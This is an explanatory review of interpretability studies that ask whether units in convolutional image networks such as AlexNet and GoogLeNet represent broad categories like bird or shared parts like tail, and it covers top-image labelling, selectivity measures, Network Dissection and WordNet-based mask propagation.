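# Do units in convolutional image networks encode superordinate categories such as bird or tail?

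## The question and the terms it needs

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise what an image shows. The best-known set of examples is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with narrow labels such as robin, hen and ostrich. The labels do not record that all three are birds or that all three have tails. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have asked whether parts of the network come to stand for these wider categories anyway. The answer depends a good deal on what "part", "category" and "stand for" mean, and similar claims in the literature often use these terms differently.

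### Networks, layers and units

The first layer of the network passes a set of small filters over the image, which is a grid of pixels. Each filter is a small block of numbers called weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. The results for one filter form a grid with one value per position, called the filter's activation map. A high value in the upper left of the map means that the pattern the filter responds to is in the upper left of the image. The next layer passes new filters over the stack of maps, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each group of neighbours.

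In a convolutional layer, a unit is one such filter with its map, also called a channel. Many networks end in fully connected layers, where a unit is one neuron that takes in every value from the layer below and produces a single number for the whole image. The network studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) has a typical early design. Its first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 values, and its fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Above these are two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, which have no maps.

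Each value in a map depends on a limited patch of the image. In the last pooling layer of that network, the patch could in theory be 195 pixels across. Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of the image one at a time, recorded how the activation changed, and found that the patch that affected it was about 70 pixels across on average. So a unit at that depth can respond to a tail regardless of what the rest of the image shows.

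The final layer has one neuron for each training label. A function called softmax turns the raw scores z of these neurons into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's answer is the label k with the largest p. Training usually adjusts the weights to lower −log p(correct label), averaged over the training images. This penalty depends only on the probability of the correct label. If the network gives a photograph of a robin a probability of 0.6 for robin, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to hen or to fire engine. The objective therefore does not directly reward the network for treating robins and hens as alike. If a category of birds forms inside the network, this is presumably because birds look alike, or because features common to birds help to tell each kind of bird from everything else.

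### Levels of categories

Much of the vocabulary for narrow and wide categories comes from psychology, particularly from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976). They define a taxonomy as a system of categories related by class inclusion. For example, every kitchen chair is a chair, and every chair is a piece of furniture. They argued that one level of a taxonomy, the basic level, is special. It is the most inclusive level at which members of a category still share many attributes, and chair is an example. Furniture is superordinate to chair, and its members share only a few attributes. Kitchen chair is subordinate to chair, and most of what is true of kitchen chairs is also true of other chairs.

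This idea is based on a quantity called cue validity. Wings are a more valid cue for bird the more common they are among birds and the less common they are among other things. A category's cue validity is the sum of the validities of its attributes, so it can exceed one and is not a probability. According to Rosch and colleagues, this sum is highest at the basic level, because members of a superordinate category have too few attributes in common, and subordinate categories share most of their attributes with neighbouring categories.

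In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) describe the 1,000 ImageNet categories used to train most image classifiers as mostly subordinate, with 120 breeds of dog among them. They say such labels may suit training a dog expert, but the resulting structure is very unlike that of an average person.

Bird is an awkward example of a superordinate category because it behaved like a basic one in the original experiment. Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list the attributes of 90 named things, with twenty students to each name, and kept the attributes that at least six of the twenty had listed. Furniture got three attributes. Table, lamp and chair got nine on average, and their subordinates only slightly more. Bird, the intended superordinate of cardinal, eagle and sparrow, got eleven, while those three averaged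 14.7. After seven judges checked the lists, bird had fourteen attributes and furniture had none. Experts might differ from these students, and Rosch and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who studies fish would place the basic level at trout and salmon. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) also consider it important to ask how far the basic level depends on structure in the world and how far on the mind of the perceiver.

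Birds have feathers, wings, a beak and a broadly similar outline, while pieces of furniture or clothing look much less alike. Of the ten attributes that survived the judges' check for the superordinates outside biology, seven were very general functions, and a photograph does not show a function in the way it shows a beak. A unit that responds to every bird would be evidence for a category of similar-looking things, so it would be much less surprising than a unit that responds to every piece of furniture.

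Applied to networks, "superordinate" has a plainer meaning than in Rosch's work: a category is superordinate if it contains several of the labels in use. Bird contains many of ImageNet's classes. In PASCAL VOC, a collection of images in which people outlined objects pixel by pixel, bird is itself a label, with no narrower labels beneath it. Ahn and colleagues trained one network with bird as one of its ten outputs. A bird unit would be expected in that network, but in a network trained on ImageNet it would represent a category that the labels don't include. Researchers often train a network on one set of labels and describe its units with another, so calling a unit's label "superordinate" is incomplete without specifying the set.

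### Bird and tail in WordNet

To decide which categories lie above robin, researchers need an inventory of concepts and the relations between them. They usually use WordNet, a lexical database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes its basic entry, the synset, as a set of words that can express the same sense. "Robin", "American robin" and "Turdus migratorius" make up one synset. An ambiguous word belongs to several synsets. HyperDic's *bird*, a web page that reproduces WordNet's entries for the word, lists five senses of the noun, including a shuttlecock and a jeer from an audience.

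Two relations between synsets matter for networks. A hypernym is the wider concept in a sentence of the form "an x is a kind of y", so bird is a hypernym of robin. A meronym is the part in a sentence of the form "a y has an x", so wing is a meronym of bird. With some technical levels left out, the region around robin looks like this:

```
animal
└─ vertebrate          has part: tail
   └─ bird             has part: beak, wing, feather, uropygium
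      └─ passerine
         └─ thrush
            └─ robin
```

Hypernym links pass properties from a general category down to more specific ones. A robin is a bird, so lexicographers who record that birds have beaks don't need to record it again for robins. Tail is linked to bird in the same way. HyperDic's entry for bird doesn't list tail as a part, but ConceptNet's entry *en tail (n)* makes tail a part of vertebrate, and a bird is a vertebrate. ConceptNet is a knowledge graph (a set of concepts joined by named relations) that draws on WordNet among other sources. Tail and bird are also connected through the uropygium, the rear part of a bird's body from which the tail feathers grow. The uropygium is a direct part of bird, and ConceptNet classes it as a type of tail. A program that looks only for a direct link between the two words will miss both connections.

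Categories can also inherit parts that their members lack. Miller and colleagues warn against attaching parts too high in the hierarchy. If wheels are attached to vehicles in general, sleds inherit them, so the lexicographers created a separate synset for wheeled vehicles. Attaching tail to vertebrate causes the same problem, because frogs and people then inherit tails. A part also tends to belong to many kinds of whole. WordNet's documentation gives the handle as the extreme case and describes it as surprising that such different handles cause so little confusion.

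Bird and tail are broad in different ways. Bird is a kind that includes many species, such as robins, while tail is a part that many kinds share. The three levels from psychology do not apply to tail, because Rosch and colleagues excluded groups whose members are parts of a whole, such as the parts of the body. The two cases also need different tests. To test a unit for bird, a researcher can compare its responses to images from all the bird classes with its responses to the rest. No set of ImageNet classes corresponds to tail, because dogs and robins both have tails and a photograph of either may not show one. The researcher has to check whether the high values in the unit's activation map fall where the tails are.

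Only birds have feathers, so a unit that responds to feathers will respond to nearly every photograph of a bird. A count of images cannot distinguish this unit from one that responds to the whole animal, but the map helps here too. Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts with names, such as the eyes and mouth of a face, are functional parts, and that the parts that matter for visual recognition may be different. A network could therefore make heavy use of shared parts without having a unit for tails.

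### Four claims

Someone who writes that a network "encodes" bird may be making any of these claims:

1. One unit responds to all members of the category (the single-unit claim).
2. Several units each respond to some members, and together they cover the category (the group claim).
3. A classifier can recover the category from the activations of a whole layer (the layer claim).
4. The labels that researchers have given to the units are related in a knowledge graph (the graph claim).

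If a single unit encodes bird, it should respond to robins, hens and ostriches alike, but not to most other things. Even if the fifty images that activate a unit most are all birds, its weaker responses may go to something else, so the choice of images matters. Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. A unit's label is helpful but not sufficient evidence. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) name each unit after the annotated concept with which it aligns best, which may be a colour, texture, part, object or scene. The best match may still be loose, so a unit for ducks and geese could be labelled bird if the annotations contain nothing narrower.

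The group claim can be satisfied trivially. The last layer of an ImageNet network has an output neuron for robin, one for hen and one for ostrich, and if the network classifies well, the neurons for all its bird classes together cover the birds in its label set. But here the researcher has simply chosen which neurons to group. The claim becomes interesting when there is some other basis for the group, for instance when switching off these units damages the recognition of birds more than switching off an equal number of others. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) first groups the components of an image network, ResNet50v2, by annotation, so that everything that matches dog goes into one group. This makes it easier to see what the network contains, but the analyst still forms the group. A separate analysis then traces how the network uses such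 groups to arrive at an output, with the class ox as an example.

Evidence for the layer claim comes from training a classifier on a layer's activations. Ahn and colleagues trained a network on thirty basic categories only, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to the 1,568 values of its last convolutional layer. The classifier sorted new images into ten superordinate categories, including bird, with an accuracy of 0.90. A network trained on those ten labels reached 0.93 by the same procedure. However, accuracy for the thirty basic categories from the first network's layer was 0.87, and a layer that separates thirty categories that well already contains much of the information a classifier needs to sort them into ten groups. A comparison with arbitrary groupings of the same thirty categories would make it clearer how much of the 0.90 reflects real superordinate structure.

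Another way to look for the category in a layer is to check which classes lie close together. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes one vector for each of the 1,000 classes of VGG16, a widely used network, and finds clusters that correspond to broad concepts such as living things. The paper notes that similar concepts also look similar, so the clusters may reflect appearance more than taxonomy. Neither result requires a unit for bird. If such a unit exists, a classifier can find the category in the layer by relying on that unit and ignoring the rest, but finding the category in the layer does not show that such a unit exists.

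The graph claim depends least on the network. Lexicographers placed robin and hen under bird in WordNet, so a unit labeled robin and a unit labeled hen have linked labels even if both labels are wrong or the network uses neither unit. To establish the claim, a researcher only needs to match the labels to the right concepts in the graph, though this matching can go wrong. To learn something about the network, the researcher has to derive a prediction from the link and test it. For example, units with linked labels might respond to the same images more often than random pairs do, or removing all units under bird might reduce accuracy on bird classes but not on dog classes.

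## Units studied by eye and by their responses to groups of classes

A simple way to test the single-unit claim is to collect the images that most activate a unit and see what they have in common. Early researchers did this informally, with a few images per unit. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues surveyed whole layers this way. Much of the later disagreement is about how well the images that most activate a unit represent the rest of its behaviour.

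### Naming units from their strongest images

For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated it most and cut out the region it responded to in each. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. They also placed the theme at one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. A unit's precision was the percentage of its images that fitted the theme. The counts by level include only units with a precision above 75%, which was around 60% of the units in each layer.

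The survey covered two networks with the same architecture. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 1.3 million images, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and street, from 2.4 million images. In both, units for simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes became more common later. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, with a peak around the fourth convolutional layer. The scene network had more units for whole objects, although its labels named only scenes. In its last pooling layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects.

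Object units probably form in the scene network because they help to tell scenes apart. When Zhou and colleagues removed annotated objects from bedroom pictures, keeping only as much as the network needed to recognise the scene, the bed remained in 87% of cases. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative for classifying scenes, but at only 0.54 with how often it appeared. If the same holds for ImageNet, a bird unit should form to the extent that it helps to separate the 1,000 classes, regardless of how many photographs show birds.

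The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs in its last pooling layer and several more for parts of dogs, such as legs. These look like superordinate units because ImageNet labels breeds, but a worker could reasonably type "dog" whether the 60 images showed only terriers or dogs of all kinds. The scene network's units suggest that a unit with a broad label may respond to only part of the category. Six units detected lamps, each of a particular type, and nine detected people, each at a different scale or engaged in a different activity. Each category was split across several units, which is better evidence that groups of units encode superordinate categories than that single units do.

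### The strongest images and all the others

In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) disputed calling hidden units "detectors". They studied AlexNet, the 2012 network whose architecture Zhou and colleagues had used. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers.

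One of these units looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies if judged only by the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 of which show a Monarch (a precision of 98%). The network correctly classified 1,182 other Monarchs that activated the unit less strongly, including 72 that did not activate it at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best balances missing Monarchs against including other images, about 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs.

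Part of this is due to rarity. Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images, so if one in ten of the other images passes a threshold, they outnumber the Monarchs by nearly sixty to one. But the same effect occurs with a common category. Suppose that a researcher shows a unit 10,000 images, 500 of them birds, and gets these results:

| Activation | Birds | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| above 80 | 57 | 3 |
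| 40 to 80 | 243 | 700 |
| below 40 | 200 | 8,797 |

A researcher who looks at the 60 images that activate the unit most sees 57 birds and calls it a bird unit with a precision of 95%. But only 57 of the 500 birds, or 11%, activate the unit above a threshold of 80. Lowering the threshold to 40 captures 300 birds, or 60%, but also 703 other images, so 70% of the images above the threshold are not birds. The 95% precision shows how likely an image with a very high activation is to be a bird, while the other figures show how well the unit separates birds from everything else.

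Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a detector only if it has more hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms, at some threshold. The invented bird unit fails at both thresholds, missing most birds at 80 and producing more false alarms than hits at 40. For the best AlexNet unit by their strictest measure, only 8% of the Monarch images produced a higher activation than every image of another class. They accept that how selective a detector must be is a question of terminology, and that some units respond to features more common in one class than in others. They also mention evidence that removing selective units tends to harm performance on the matching class most.

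Strong responses arguably also deserve more weight, because an activation of 90 contributes three times as much to the next layer's sums as an activation of 30 from the same unit. Counting false alarms may therefore overstate how much a unit's weak responses to other things affect the network.

Another common measure compares averages. If μ_A is a unit's mean activation over the images of class A, and μ_B is its mean over all other images, the unit's selectivity for A is:

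(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

A unit that responds to one image of a class and to nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, even if the class has a thousand images. One AlexNet unit scored 0.94 for a class that supplied only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly. Another scored 0.813 for maypole and 0.808 for chainsaw, so its scores barely distinguish the two classes.

The study scores AlexNet's units against ImageNet's narrow classes, which limits what it can show about superordinate categories. A perfect dog unit would respond equally to all 120 breeds and to nothing else. If each breed had the same number of images, 119 out of every 120 images that activated the unit would be false alarms for any given breed. That false-alarm figure of over 99% is about the same as the Monarch unit's, yet the dog unit would be exactly what the single-unit claim describes. The figures for narrow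 classes can therefore rule out a unit for Monarchs without ruling out one for butterflies or insects.

Gale and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that strongly activated units in AlexNet, and asked volunteers whether the pictures for each unit had an object, animal or place in common. For one unit in the fifth convolutional layer, all the volunteers said yes, and their label was "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the measure based on averages assigned the unit to the class "monitor". At least 80% of volunteers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the units in that layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units. The instructions asked for simple names, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish", so a broad label may reflect the instructions more than the unit.

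### Parts that several kinds share

Top images can mislead about parts in the same way. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet's classes and then to detect the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC. They tested 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, using PASCAL-Part, which adds outlines of parts to the PASCAL images. PASCAL-Part labels a cow's head and a horse's head as different parts.

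They treated every peak in a unit's activation map as a guess about where a part was. The patch of the image behind a peak is usually larger than the part, so they fitted a regression for each pair of unit and part to move and resize the guessed box. A guess counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 0.4. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. They then calculated average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a unit's guesses locate many instances of the part and few of them are false. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for the combination of units with the best score.

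The test was lenient because the network was given only cut-outs of the relevant kind of object, taken from images it had trained on. The best single units averaged 6.1 over all parts without the regression and 19.0 with it, and combining units raised the average to 24.2. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues said a part "emerges". For 71 parts, a combination of units detected more than half of the instances, but many of these combinations also responded to other regions.

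In a second test, two expert annotators looked at the ten images of each kind of object that activated each unit most strongly. If the highlighted regions covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotators named it. They found units for 59 of the 105 parts, and for 29 more that PASCAL-Part does not annotate, such as a bird's belly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher count to using ten images, since the first test also counted false guesses and missed instances across the whole dataset against the units. For each kind of object, an average of 18 of the layer's 256 units responded consistently to a part.

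Scores for tails were low. For cat tails, the best unit in the last convolutional layer scored 2.2, and the best combination, of 24 units, scored 6.1. The best combination for cow tails scored 4.5. By comparison, horse torsos reached 72.3 and cat heads 59.1. Small parts generally scored lower, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score, but bicycle and motorbike wheels, which are very useful for recognising these vehicles, scored well despite their size. The test may account for some of the failure with tails, because they vary so much in size and shape that the regression has trouble fitting a box to them. Still, these results give little support for a tail unit.

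There is better evidence of sharing for wheels and legs. Some of the units in the best combination for car wheels also worked for bicycle wheels, and a few units responded to similar parts across several kinds of object. But one unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It might be responding to the place where an object meets the ground, but this is only a guess. The detection test scored cow parts only inside cut-outs of cows, so a unit could score well for cow legs while responding just as strongly to car wheels.

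Networks trained on different labels also differed in how well they represented parts. With the best combinations in the last convolutional layer, an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet averaged 23.2, and one trained on scenes averaged 18.1. This agrees with the survey by Zhou and colleagues, in which the network trained on objects had more units for parts.

A pattern of activity across many units could also represent a part. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) treated the values of all the units in a layer at one image location as a vector, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. They compared the patches that best matched each cluster with patches drawn at random from its top 500, which partly guards against the best matches being unrepresentative. Roughly 70% of the clusters looked consistent, compared with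 roughly 30% of single units. The best clusters were also better at finding marked points on cars, with a mean average precision of 0.45 (on a scale from 0 to 1) against 0.38 for the best single units. A classifier trained on the marked points reached 0.58.

The clusters therefore seem to represent parts better than single units do, but they provide little evidence about parts that several kinds of object share. Wang and colleagues built a separate set of clusters for each of six kinds of vehicle, so a cluster for car wheels is not evidence that the network represents wheels in general. Some clusters also responded to two to four different parts that look alike.

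### Units for birds, vehicles and devices

A category such as bird is easier to test than a part such as tail, because it corresponds to a set of ImageNet classes. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, built a visual tool for such tests and applied it to an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, which is a deeper network than AlexNet. The tool shows a unit's average response to each class, with the classes arranged in the order of WordNet's hierarchy. If a unit responds to a whole group of classes, those responses appear as a continuous bright band.

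For a chosen group G, the tool also ranks units by a relevance score:

R = (first quartile of responses to images in G) / (third quartile of responses to images outside G)

A unit's response to an image is the sum of the values in its map. The score is the 25th percentile of the unit's responses to images in the group, divided by the 75th percentile of its responses to the other images. It is high when the unit responds consistently to the group and weakly to most other images.

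A unit with a high score can still produce many false alarms. If R is 1 and 500 of 10,000 images show birds, about 375 birds lie above the common level, along with about 2,375 other images. A larger R separates the birds more clearly from three quarters of the other images, but it does not limit how strongly the unit responds to the remaining quarter, which can include an entire unrelated group. Alsallakh and colleagues found that some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, which they attribute to pose features the two groups share.

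In an early layer of GoogLeNet, no unit responded specifically to wheeled vehicles. In a later layer, the highest-ranked units could separate them from other classes. But a unit that responds only to wheels would also rank highly, just as one that responds only to feathers would for birds.

Alsallakh and colleagues describe a combination of shape and pose features that distinguishes birds, mammals and insects, which is a weaker finding than a single unit for each group. Identifying fishes and geological formations depended partly on background, so a unit that ranks highly for fishes might respond to water. Pictures of fish out of water could test this. Colour and some textures tended to be shared across groups. Strawberries, for example, activated one unit for red objects and others for dots, bumps and roughly triangular shapes.

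No unit's responses differed significantly between devices and other classes. Alsallakh and colleagues conclude that devices vary too much and that the network develops features for individual classes instead. The contrast with birds fits the psychology of categories, since devices share functions more than looks.

Gale and colleagues also tested one broad category, buses, in GoogLeNet. ImageNet has three classes of bus (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). They examined 25 units that had been identified as bus detectors by Network Dissection, a method for labelling units from annotated images. Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 images. At most, 58 of the 100 images that activated a unit most strongly were buses, and several units had no buses in their top 100. The unit with the best Network Dissection score had none, although its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other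 images.

These results count against calling the units bus detectors, and the narrowness of ImageNet's classes does not explain them here. However, only 0.3% of the test images were buses, so a unit with 58 buses in its top 100 images has nearly 200 times as many as expected by chance. It is fair to say that this unit responds more strongly to buses than to most things, which is a much weaker claim than saying it detects buses.

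### A dog-head unit traced through the weights

All these studies infer what a unit stands for from its responses. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) add evidence from the weights, which show how a unit combines the outputs of earlier units. One of their main examples, from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), is a unit that they believe detects dog heads from any angle. They support this with an image generated to activate the unit strongly and with photographs that strongly activate it, and they suggest testing the unit with a 3D model of a dog's head shown from different angles.

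The weights suggest how the unit comes to respond to heads in different poses. Over three layers, one group of units responds to dog heads that face left and another to heads that face right. Each group has negative weights to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head reduces the response of the right-facing units. Later units have positive weights from both groups and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

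The positions of the weights also make the label "dog head" more credible than a set of top images could on its own. In the units for a head with a neck, a head increases the activation only if it is on the correct side of the neck. Where the two pathways join, the positive weights extend in different directions from the centre for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts meet at the same point. A unit that responded to fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement would not need weights positioned this way.

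Dogs span many ImageNet classes, so the dog-head unit is broader than any one breed. The circuit explains how the unit handles different poses, but not how evenly it responds to different breeds. In principle, a network could build a bird unit in the same way, by combining units for different kinds of bird. The dog-head circuit is a single, carefully chosen example, and Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their account of it by editing the weights.

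They also found polysemantic units, which do not fit a single label. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, rather than a subtle property they share.

Olah and colleagues regard one middle-layer unit, which responds to windows above wheels, as a pure car detector. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them. A researcher who checked that layer one unit at a time would count responses to cars as false alarms of dog units, and could conclude that the layer had no representation of cars.

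## Labelling units from annotated images and a word taxonomy

Naming units by eye requires a person to inspect each unit, usually by looking at only the images that activate it most. Network Dissection instead uses a large set of images in which annotators have already outlined objects and their parts. A program compares each unit's activation maps with these outlines and gives the unit the name of the best match. The program can choose only among names that the annotators used, so later researchers added a word taxonomy to supply broader names.

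### From activation maps to labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined five sets of annotated images into a collection called Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, but a longer account of the method by Zhou and colleagues gives a total of 1,197, probably because some words, such as "skyscraper", name both an object and a scene. Annotators outlined most objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program labelled the colour of each pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black.

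Broden merges part labels that PASCAL-Part keeps separate for each animal, so the label "leg" covers the legs of any animal. This gives Broden ready-made masks for some part categories. It has none for a broad category such as "animal", because the annotators labelled each animal more specifically, for example as a dog or a cat.

To score a unit k, Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and collect all the values in the unit's maps. They then set a threshold T_k that only 0.5% of these values exceed:

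P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

A map of 13 by 13 has 169 values, so on average fewer than one value per image passes. Each unit has its own threshold, which means that every unit is active on about the same total area, however strong or weak its responses are. The program enlarges each map to the size of the annotated image by interpolation and marks the pixels above T_k as the unit's active region, M_k(x). It compares this region with the concept mask L_c(x), the pixels that annotators marked as showing concept c:

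IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The sums run over all images x that have at least one label of the same type as c, so an image without annotated parts does not lower a unit's score for a part. Because the program adds up the pixels before dividing, a unit's score for car falls with every car it misses anywhere in the collection and with every active pixel outside a car. The 60 images that activate the unit most strongly give little information about either kind of error.

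Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, they label it only with the highest-scoring one. They describe a layer by the number of different labels its units receive.

MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, has published results for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Of the layer's 256 units, 102 reach the threshold of 0.04, and they have 64 different labels. Only sixteen units reach 0.10, and the highest score is 0.19, for a car unit. The labels that pass include two parts that many kinds of object share, wheel (0.13) and head (0.08). No unit has tail or bird as its best label, even below the threshold, though detecting either may be of little use in a network trained only on scenes.

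Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with human raters. Each rater saw fifteen images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered units of a scene-trained AlexNet for which raters had already confirmed a description from the 2014 survey. In the last convolutional layer, which had 194 such units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of the last layer's labels for object units, 39% for texture units and 75% for part units, though there were only sixteen part units.

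These raters could not tell when a label was too broad. If all fifteen images show dogs, "animal" describes them as well as "dog" does. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested for this problem by adding a unit's correct label to randomly chosen images until twice as many images had it. A score based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly did not fall noticeably for any unit. So the 71% measures how well the labels fit those images, not whether the labels are at the right level of a taxonomy.

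### How low a bar 0.04 is

Freiesleben (2023) finds the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and criticizes Bau and colleagues for not explaining it. Even the best units Bau and colleagues show reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, which did best by their count, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Many units may also match the same concept, up to 37 in the case of airplane.

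How demanding the cut-off is depends on the size of the concept. The threshold makes each unit active on roughly 0.5% of the total area. For a unit active on exactly that much, an IoU of 0.04 implies the following:

| Area the concept covers | Part of the active region that lies on the concept | Compared with a randomly placed region | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 times as much | 0.20 |
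| 0.5% | 8% | 15 times as much | 1.00 |
| 5% | 42% | 8 times as much | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 8 times as much | 0.04 |

The 0.04 cut-off is low for a concept as large as the unit's active region, since 92% of that region can lie on other things, though the overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. For a concept that covers an eighth of the total image area, a unit reaches 0.04 only if all its active pixels lie on the concept. A superordinate category covers at least as much area as any of its members, so the same cut-off can be easy to reach for dog but impossible for animal.

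The maps are also coarse. Each value in a 13 by 13 map covers a sizeable patch of the image, so even the map of a unit that responded only to airplanes could not follow the outline of a wing. An IoU of 0.30 is therefore better than it sounds, and does not mean that the unit is correct 30% of the time.

Some labels could still pass by luck, because the program picks the best of more than a thousand labels for each unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures came from a rotation, which later layers could undo, so they held the same information. The number of different labels that passed fell by 80%. Luck alone would have produced as many labels for the mixtures as for the original units, so most of the labels must depend on something special about the units. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the IoU cut-off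 did not change how networks ranked. This supports comparisons between networks but gives little support to the label of any one unit.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) share the worry about small scores. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, they propose a significance test for whether a unit's activations are systematically higher on images of a concept than on all other images. A significant result rules out an accidental match, but in a collection of 50,000 images even a weak tendency can be significant. They also tried Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known. It labelled about 95% of these units correctly in two networks trained to outline objects, but only about 19% in three ImageNet classifiers. The method probably did worse on the classifiers because their output units give one number for the whole image rather than an activation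 map.

A score just above 0.04 is a sign that the unit's strongest responses are related in some way to the concept, but it is weak grounds for calling the unit a "detector", as Gale and colleagues' tests of supposed bus detectors showed.

### What a flat list of labels leaves out

Suppose that annotators have outlined twenty kinds of animal, that each kind covers 100 pixels, and that a unit is active on 5 pixels of each and on nothing else. Every active pixel is on an animal, so the unit is a strong candidate for an animal unit. But its IoU with each kind is only 5/195, or 0.026, which is too low for Network Dissection to label it. A mask for animal would cover all 2,000 pixels, and the unit's IoU with that mask would be 100/2,000, or 0.05, which is high enough for it to be labelled.

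Bau and colleagues show a unit of this sort in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. They describe it as responding to a generalisation, but the method can give it only one name from the list. They warn that a unit for a concept missing from Broden will score badly. Zhou and colleagues mention units for things that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room, and for things narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool.

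A flat list also doesn't connect related labels, such as building, house and skyscraper, which have separate units in the results from MIT CSAIL. If annotators labelled a building only as a house, its pixels are missing from the mask for building, so a unit that responds to all kinds of buildings scores lower for responding to that house.

The activation threshold also affects how broad a unit's label is. Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold to find specific concepts. When they loosened it, more units received general labels such as colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit labelled painting and another labelled horse were both relabelled brown. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same shift from objects to colours in 100 randomly chosen units. Strong and weak ranges of activation gave different kinds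 of label even when the ranges were equally wide, so the larger active region does not fully explain the shift. A unit's weaker responses may therefore follow a different concept from its strongest ones, and a search limited to the top 0.5% of activations would miss that concept.

### Masks for concepts that nobody outlined

Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, get around the missing labels with WordNet. They tie each of Broden's object labels to a synset and then build masks for the wider concepts above it. A pixel that shows a cat also shows a feline, a carnivore and an animal, so the mask of a wider concept is the union of the masks beneath it:

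L_animal(x) = L_dog(x) ∪ L_cat(x) ∪ …

This procedure, called mask propagation, requires no new outlines and raised the number of concepts from 672 object labels to 1,177. Massidda and Bacciu applied it only to objects, following "is a kind of" links, so their results provide no evidence about tails or wheels.

Massidda and Bacciu examined the last layers of three networks trained on scenes (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and a DenseNet). They used the same 0.5% activation threshold as Network Dissection, but kept every concept above the IoU cut-off instead of only the best one. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched some unit came from propagation, even at low cut-offs. Massidda and Bacciu conclude that propagation improves on Network Dissection, which could not have found these matches.

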